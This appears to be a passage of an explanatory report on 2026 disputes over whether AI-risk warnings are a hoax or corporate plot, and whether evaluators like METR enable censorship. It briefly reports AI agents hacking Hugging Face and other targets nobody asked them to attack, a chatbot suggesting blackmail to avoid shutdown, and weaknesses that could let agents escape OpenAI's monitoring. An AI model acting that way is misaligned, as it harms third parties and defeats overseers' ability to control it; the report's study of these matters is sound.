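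Surveys by Uscinski and colleagues come closest to measuring the belief that companies or officials have exaggerated the danger of AI for their own ends. They asked Americans about a claim of the same form, that the threat of the coronavirus had been "exaggerated by political groups who want to damage President Trump". In March 2020, 29% agreed, and in October 31% did. Belief in more exotic claims fell over roughly the following year. The share who thought the virus was a means of installing tracking devices in people's bodies fell from 18% in June 2020 to 12% in May 2021. In the same period, the share who thought the number of deaths had been exaggerated rose from 29% to 36%, although a person can believe that without believing in a plot. A few questions in one country are thin evidence, but they suggest that belief in exaggeration lasts better than belief in more exotic claims.

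## September 2026: warnings from AI companies called a hoax and a plot

On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump backed the claim that people had invented or inflated the danger of AI. He wrote on social media that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Two days earlier, the heads of the leading AI companies had called for their own industry to slow down.

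### From the "Doomer Industrial Complex" to the "Hoax Buster"

Trump's allies had been making a similar charge for almost a year. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the alleged plot, in which billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, spent $1 billion turning the public against AI. Sacks was relying on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI, and had traced much of their money to a few donors.

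The warnings became much more prominent in the summer of 2026. OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that his post had 104 million views by the next day, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly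 agreed with him about the risk.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

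He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that pacing would be worth its cost and that the companies would need government help with international coordination.

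Trump's posts followed on Monday. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He compared the fear of AI to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the conspiracy. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

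The same day, Trump telephoned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference run by All-In, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Trump assured the audience over the loudspeaker that the robots would not be taking over. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested the week before that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks was milder in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

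### Hoax, accord and guardrails

Two weeks later Trump asked the companies to promise precautions against the danger he had called a hoax. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

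Trump also changed his position on working with China. In early October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November he discussed AI with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). He gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

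A government has little reason to seek guardrails against a danger that doesn't exist. Trump may have wanted only to calm voters or to get something else from Xi, but his conduct supports the hoax claim less than his posts do.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He again rejected a pause. Two of the stronger elements, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), are a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one and a government power to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the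 same day at the start of December.

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which implies that the rules would protect the companies asking for them. Trump's complaint is almost the opposite, because he thinks strict rules would bankrupt those companies.

Critics have variously called the warnings advertising, a distraction from harm that AI already does, a way to shut out competitors, and an operation by the Democratic Party.

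### Warnings as advertising

Commentators on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, have dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity as industry hype, because an AI that powerful also sounds capable of handling a company's accounts.

David Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University who has spent years critiquing manifestos by tech executives, accepts only part of this. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says that the employees who raise the alarm believe their own warnings, and that a new cycle of hype is a by-product. He gives them little credit for sincerity, because he thinks most of them belong to a community that has talked itself into extreme conclusions.

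The warnings did not scare off investors. Late in September, Reuters reported on Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, in which the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because American securities law punishes companies that hide serious risks from investors. A company might include such a warning because it believed in the danger or only because it feared a lawsuit.

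Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as advertising, because Coxon called the employer irresponsible and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Share prices also slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, because a slower build-out would mean fewer orders for chips and construction materials. The warnings may plausibly work as advertising, but there is little evidence that this is the reason for them.

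### Warnings as a distraction

Some advocates of civil rights and consumer protection worry that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is harming now. Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability. In an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, she says that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field and that AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

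In 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, pointed out that when OpenAI called for regulation, it asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold of power. Such rules would leave out everything the company was already selling.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, and others saw headlines about AI's present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

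So the distraction theory looks wrong about the public. It may still be right about legislators, who have limited time in each session, but no experiment has tested that. Whether West's charge holds depends on where a rule sets its threshold, and the threshold at issue in November 2026 was low enough to cover products already on sale.

### Rules that rivals cannot afford

Sacks's claim of regulatory capture rests on that low threshold. Legislators often decide which models a safety rule covers by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the objection he made on 30 November. Training the leading models takes about 10²⁷ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would also cover models trained with a hundredth as much computation. Smaller developers would then bear costs intended for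 the largest companies.

Fixed costs do favour large firms, whether or not anyone intends it. If an audit cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a company with $20 million would spend half. The European Union's AI Act already uses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that need extra scrutiny, so Anthropic did not invent it. Lawmakers could meet the objection by raising the threshold or exempting small firms. If Anthropic fought such a change, Sacks's suspicion would look much more plausible.

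Many people on the left share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience, but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, in part because they would make competitors adopt tests and audits it already uses. He adds that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) wonders whether the companies simply want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

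These critics agree about the motive, but Sacks wants fewer rules, while Karpf and Noah want somebody other than the companies to write the rules.

Amodei's essays partly support the accusation. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. He says both things openly and defends the controls on national security grounds. An outsider can fairly conclude that he wants a form of safety that lets his company keep its position.

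Sacks also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down, a question that *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents as decisive. Part of the answer is that a company that slows down alone may be overtaken, and competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The question applies better to precautions that a company can take alone. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, but critics question the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei named.

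A leaked bill gives better evidence of what Anthropic wanted in private. On 16 October *Politico* published the confidential AI bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic then called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

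A company trying to keep out newcomers would want a licence too demanding for them to get. The leaked bill instead made it hard for the government to stop anyone. It looks more like a large firm's ordinary attempt to get light, uniform rules for itself. If it succeeds, that would also be regulatory capture, but not the kind Sacks alleged. It is closer to what Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, fears. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be too cosy with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

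The claim that the whole industry agreed on a plan is harder to defend, because companies secretly working together would not normally pay to defeat each other's legislation. In April 2026 OpenAI and Meta were backing super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit) that accused the safety movement of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

The accusers have interests too. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the administration, says that Sacks has extensive AI investments and has steered policy to benefit the industry. His investments do not refute his argument about thresholds, just as Amodei's shares do not refute the argument for evaluators. Critics of the World Health Organization made a similar charge about profit after its 2009 swine flu warning, and in that case too, the financial interests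 were easier to establish than the motive.

### The donors and the midterms

The partisan accusation came mainly from the right. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and Sacks included former Biden officials in what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Strom (2026) makes the case at more length in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*. He writes that Barack Obama wanted AI to be the top campaign issue, Democratic leaders in Congress wanted to cancel a recess to write AI laws, and the companies wanted an outside organisation to become the industry's regulator in practice. Strom compares this to COVID-19, when he thinks officials used fear to gain power. He concedes that there is a "kernel of truth" in the warnings, and would rather make companies liable for harm than have the government regulate them.

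This is the belief that the danger is exaggerated, which outlasted the more exotic stories about the pandemic and is now applied to AI. It has some basis in fact, because a party that finds a popular issue seven weeks before an election will use it. But no one has shown that Democrats organised the employees' letter or Coxon's resignation. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's proposal, had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024. Earlier in 2026, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had endorsed a declaration on AI alongside Bernie Sanders.

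The timing also weakens the claim that the warnings were a scare meant to win the midterm elections, because the companies asked for limits again in December, after the 3 November vote.

The claim about donors is stronger. Weiss-Blatt estimates that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. She calls the result a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was by far the largest donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so some people who fund warnings about AI have also had a stake in a company that might gain from the response to them.

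Some of the newer money goes to online creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration.

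One creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video failed at first, but it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deeper in Anthropic's paper. People can object to that change without believing in secret coordination.

Sacks goes further and claims that this money created Americans' distrust. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides charitable funding. The donors had also spent most of the previous decade funding research and efforts to persuade elite institutions, and their groups turned to mass audiences only around 2025. The public's fears don't match the alleged propaganda, either. The Seismic Foundation,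 a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damaged relationships.

Opponents of regulation have spent similar or larger sums on persuasion. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI rules. If funding like this discredits arguments about oversight, it does so on both sides.

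### How well the defence holds

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the fullest reply to these accusations. He has long been sympathetic to effective altruism and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI ends in catastrophe. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" and offers three arguments.

Alexander first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for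 deep learning, and several employees who gave up large sums to leave and speak out.

This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, though it isn't perfectly independent. Hinton worked at Google until 2023. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received grants from Open Philanthropy but does not employ the researchers who answered. The third Turing laureate, Yann LeCun, is not worried, and runs his own AI company. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger. That is compatible with the survey, because a one-in-ten chance at an unspecified date is not an imminent danger.

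Alexander also argues that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. He cites a 62-page record of a debate on 27 October 2013 in which Amodei, who then had no job in technology, discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the danger. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei spoke on a podcast about getting organisations to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent an arms race.

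This evidence is hard to rebut in Amodei's case, because nobody prepares in 2013 to market a product that won't exist for another decade. It is weaker for Altman, who wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but was proposing an AI lab to Musk by May.

Long-held beliefs also don't explain why Amodei is making new demands. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023. As late as June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described transparency laws, export controls and data on jobs as all that had seemed possible. He attributes the change to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, which is a reasonable explanation. But he could be sincere about the danger and still prefer a remedy that suits his company.

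The third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wants the government's protection shouldn't need to tell people that it may kill them, or pick a fight with the president. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI leaders had become a political liability in Washington by late October. Before that, the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its advanced models.

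This argument is the weakest of the three, because people do carry out stupid plans. A plan that fails with one administration may also have been a sensible bet on the next. Together, Alexander's arguments make it very unlikely that the companies fabricated the danger. They are much weaker against Karpf's version, in which the same person can have both honest fears and commercial interests without conflict.

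### Was the backlash a plot as well?

Supporters of oversight soon made their own accusation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on 25 September in the newsletter *Model Republic*, Tyler Johnston (2026) asked whether the attacks on people who warn about AI were earnest scepticism or a coordinated campaign tied to the industry. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against safety failures at AI companies, so he is a participant in the dispute.

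Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Each was long-standing but rose sharply right after Coxon resigned.

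Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. Johnston names Leading the Future, two other groups that oppose regulation, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. He found that commentators with no known industry ties, and some on the left, also posted heavily. He grants that many well-funded groups promote the warnings and deserve scepticism too.

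The analysis supports the claim that people with a financial or political interest did much to spread the attacks, but it does not establish that they coordinated in secret. Johnston searched for accounts making these attacks, so his sample can't show how typical they were of critics in general. The simultaneous rise is also weak evidence of coordination, because Coxon's post had 173 million views by then. Thousands of people who had never spoken to one another would react to it in the same week and borrow each other's phrases. The same search of supporters of regulation would probably also find a sudden surge among accounts with overlapping employers and donors.

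Payments for particular posts, shared scripts or private messages agreeing on what to say would be much better evidence of a secret plan. Without them, Johnston's finding is about as strong as Weiss-Blatt's map of the donors, because both show who is connected to whom and the plan itself has to be inferred. Johnston comes close to admitting this when he writes that the accusation fits the accusers "just as much" as their targets, which would make both sides open lobbies rather than conspiracies.

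### Warning and building at the same time

The companies' own actions made it easy to suspect them. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. While Altman was speaking, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

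Amodei's defence is more careful. He admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also pull its competitors towards safer practices, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders have no good way to test this defence, because they can't see what would persuade Anthropic to stop, and the company could keep building whether the defence is sincere or an excuse.

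The September warnings did get attention. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. But the warnings did not produce a law or, as that month's Quinnipiac poll showed, a matching level of trust. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, and by early December the main federal result was a voluntary pact. The Hugging Face attack had swayed the Engagious focus groups more than the executives did, perhaps because outsiders can investigate an attack without having to trust Altman or Amodei.

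That makes withheld evidence a particular problem. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They had good reason, because publishing these details could help attackers exploit the weaknesses. But people who already suspected the companies of advertising, or of working secretly with the government, now had an alarming claim about AI's power that the public could not check.

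Two things make this warning more credible than an unsupported claim. The companies brought their own switch to newer cryptographic standards forward to the first half of 2027, so they were at least acting as if the weaknesses were real. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Anyone who still calls the warning a plot would have to believe that British officials were part of it. Once organisations have replaced the vulnerable systems, the companies could publish their methods for cryptographers anywhere to check.

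## AI evaluation bodies accused of censorship

Outside evaluators could spare the public from having to take an AI company's word about its own models. Since late 2024, though, some American politicians and commentators have accused AI safety bodies of using talk of danger to decide what chatbots may say. They often compare these bodies to the agencies that dealt with disinformation on social media, the most notorious of which was a US government board that lasted less than four months in 2022.

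### The Disinformation Governance Board

Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary of homeland security, spoke about a new Disinformation Governance Board at a House hearing on 27 April 2022. His department polices borders and works against terrorism, so a board with "governance" in its name sounded as if it would have power over speech. PolitiFact found that Mayorkas did not make the board's purpose clear. Republicans called it the "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They also attacked the board's director, Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on Russian disinformation who in 2020 had cast doubt on a news story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. News organisations later authenticated some of the laptop's contents.

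For days, DHS gave few details. Seitz and Merchant wrote for the Associated Press that the lack of credible information had made the board "an instant target for criticism", and that some civil liberties advocates shared the Republicans' worry about free speech.

On 2 May DHS (2022) published a fact sheet that described the board as an internal working group without "any operational authority or capability". DHS said the board was meant to ensure that the department's existing work on disinformation respected free speech, privacy and civil rights. According to *Disinformation Governance Board*, an article in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, DHS said this work concerned falsehoods from Russia, China, Iran and criminal smuggling groups. The Wall Street Journal noted that the fact sheet did not name the board until halfway through. DHS also promised quarterly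 reports to Congress and asked the bipartisan Homeland Security Advisory Council how to address disinformation while protecting speech, though both steps would have done more good before the board was announced.

Mayorkas admitted on television that DHS could have "done a better job of communicating". When Senator Shelley Moore Capito pointed out that the "working group" had started as a board, he suggested discussing the name later, the Lynnwood Times reported.

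The board's planned role was a bigger problem than its name. DHS (2023) later released a draft of the board's charter under the Freedom of Information Act, with several neighbouring pages withheld. Under the draft, the board would "guide and support" the department's efforts against "mis-, dis-, and mal-information", while other parts of DHS would lead any operational response. The draft agrees with the fact sheet about operational power, but it gives the board a wider job than protecting civil liberties. DHS used "malinformation" to mean information based on fact but used out of context to mislead or harm, so a body that coordinates work against it may end up concerned with true statements.

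In June 2022 two Republican senators, Grassley and Hawley, wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas about documents from a whistleblower. They said the documents showed that DHS had designed its Disinformation Governance Board as a "central hub, clearinghouse and gatekeeper", and that this contradicted his testimony to the Senate. The senators were hostile to the board, and coordinating policy is not censorship. But anyone who had accepted DHS's fact sheet about the board now had reason to feel misled.

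DHS paused the board on 18 May, when Jankowicz resigned, and abolished it on 24 August after the advisory council found no need for it. No evidence has emerged that the board ever asked a company to remove a post. The "Ministry of Truth" label therefore did not fit anything the board did, and nobody has shown that it described what DHS intended. DHS made the label believable by announcing the board's name before it could explain the board's powers, and then by reassuring the public with a narrower account of the board's role than its own documents gave.

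### From social media to chatbots

*Censorship's Next Frontier*, a December 2024 staff report from the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, argued that the Biden administration was trying to control AI to suppress speech. It cited the administration's campaign against "algorithmic discrimination", its federal grants for software that detects misinformation, and its work with foreign regulators. The report called for the government to stay out of private decisions about misinformation and bias in AI models.

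The grants and the campaign existed, but they are weak evidence of a plan to control speech. A rule against software that unfairly turns down Black mortgage applicants, for example, does not affect what a chatbot may say about immigration.

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made the inference easier because it covered so much. It directed agencies to act against discrimination and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, ending both the reporting requirement and the provisions on discrimination.

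The British and American governments both renamed the AI Safety Institutes they had set up in late 2023 to test advanced models. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that the United States would not let its AI become a tool for censorship. Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the British body would become the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said its work would not change.

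In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In July Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

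The Senate Commerce Committee has warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" are turning to AI. It cites the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security that Congress created to protect national security. Around the 2020 election, CISA staff forwarded reports of false posts to social media companies. The committee calls what followed censorship and wants legislators to remember it when they design an agency for AI. Its worry about mission drift is reasonable even without a plot, since officials can widen their own remit in good faith.

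Other critics allege that people who warn about AI have a hidden aim. In September 2026, while Trump was calling the danger of AI a hoax, the conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway said that the people raising the alarm wanted "ongoing censorship and control" after he leaves office (LaChance, 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*). She combined this with a claim of regulatory capture, although a company could want rules that protect it from competitors without caring what chatbots say about politics.

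### A chain of reasoning, link by link

The Foundation for Freedom Online made the fullest version of the charge in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published on 21 September 2026. The foundation, run by former State Department official Mike Benz, campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. It argues that people who once policed speech on social media are moving into AI safety, and that embedded evaluators would give such people power over the systems that now answer the public's questions.

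| Link in the argument | Support for it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Aviv Ovadya proposed restrictions on Trump's Facebook account in 2021 | Ovadya's own published submission | Documented |
| OpenAI appointed Ovadya to an advisory committee in 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | Documented |
| Ovadya's AI work belongs to a wider project of speech control | A past fellowship and an article in a journal | Association |
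| METR belongs to the same class of partisan experts | Its work with the RAND Corporation and its chief's views on borders | Association |
| Investors in AI companies support the bodies that assess them | Records of grants and investments | Documented in part |
| Evaluators will gain influence over what AI tools say | An analogy with social media | Conjecture |

The best-supported links concern Ovadya, who studies how the public might take part in governing technology. In 2021, after Facebook had suspended Trump, Ovadya sent its Oversight Board options between a ban and full restoration. They included a seven-day delay on posts, a limit on how many Trump could publish, and review by experts. Under one option, people who wanted to see a post that broke the rules might first have to watch instructional material and answer questions about it. The foundation calls this a model of political censorship.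 Most of the options were milder than the suspension in force, but a reader can fairly dislike making people take a comprehension test before they see a politician's post.

The link to OpenAI also has some substance. The committee advised on applications for ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The suggested questions included how an assistant should treat public figures and disputed viewpoints, so a person who had worked on rules for speech did later advise an AI company on a project about such rules.

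But helping to choose grant recipients is not evaluating models, and METR does not list Ovadya among its technical staff. The argument links the two activities by grouping everyone involved under the label "AI safety".

The foundation fills this gap by pointing to Ovadya's institutional ties. He was once a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which hosted the group behind Hamilton 68, a website that claimed to track Russian influence on Twitter. Internal emails published by the journalist Matt Taibbi in 2023 showed that Twitter staff thought many of the accounts on the site's list were neither Russian nor bots. The emails are good evidence that the list was unreliable, but they don't show that it led to the censorship of "swathes" of Americans, as the foundation claims. Ovadya also wrote for the *Journal of Democracy*, but that doesn't make him an agent of its publisher, the National Endowment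 for Democracy, which Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad.

The evidence about METR is weaker still, because its chief's views on immigration have no bearing on whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound. According to the foundation, RAND, a research institute, gets more than half its money from the federal government. But Trump led that government in September 2026, so the funding is poor evidence of a network that opposes him.

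Supporting the final conjecture would require a contract that gave evaluators a say over political answers, a test that lowered a model's score for lawful opinions, or messages in which evaluators planned to use their access for either purpose. METR has published enough for anyone to start looking for such evidence.

### What METR does and who pays for it

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that says it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists 35 items published between June 2023 and November 2026, including tests of models before release, reviews of companies' risk reports, and advice on what companies should disclose. Judging by their titles and summaries, none is about what chatbots may say on political subjects. The closest is a 2024 comment on a government draft about the risks of generative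 AI, which covered misinformation and bias among other dangers.

METR's reviews in October 2026 were about control too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had given them. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two days later METR published a study of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The study found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports.

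In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low in July. It added that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

None of this proves that METR is independent, because a friendly evaluator could also publish criticism that its hosts can tolerate. The subject of METR's work is better evidence than its tone, because an organisation preparing to control political speech would probably take some interest in such speech.

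METR has documented Anthropic's control over what METR publishes, which is the reverse of the censorship accusation. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, although it used neither power. On 15 October the company announced a new arrangement that gives six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, but it can still black out confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see.

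METR is funded by donations, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, once explained that under an earlier policy METR was open to donations from such employees within limits. The companies do give METR free tokens to use their models, which it calls significant.

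METR also has more direct links to governments than the one through RAND. Britain's AI Security Institute is a donor, and the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, pays METR for technical assistance. Anyone who regards European technology law as censorship could make a better case from that contract than from a shared project with RAND. METR says the contract concerns how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

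Critics have a stronger argument about METR's closeness to the companies. The blogger Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that about 35 employees can't watch a company with thousands, that free tokens are worth a lot of money, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

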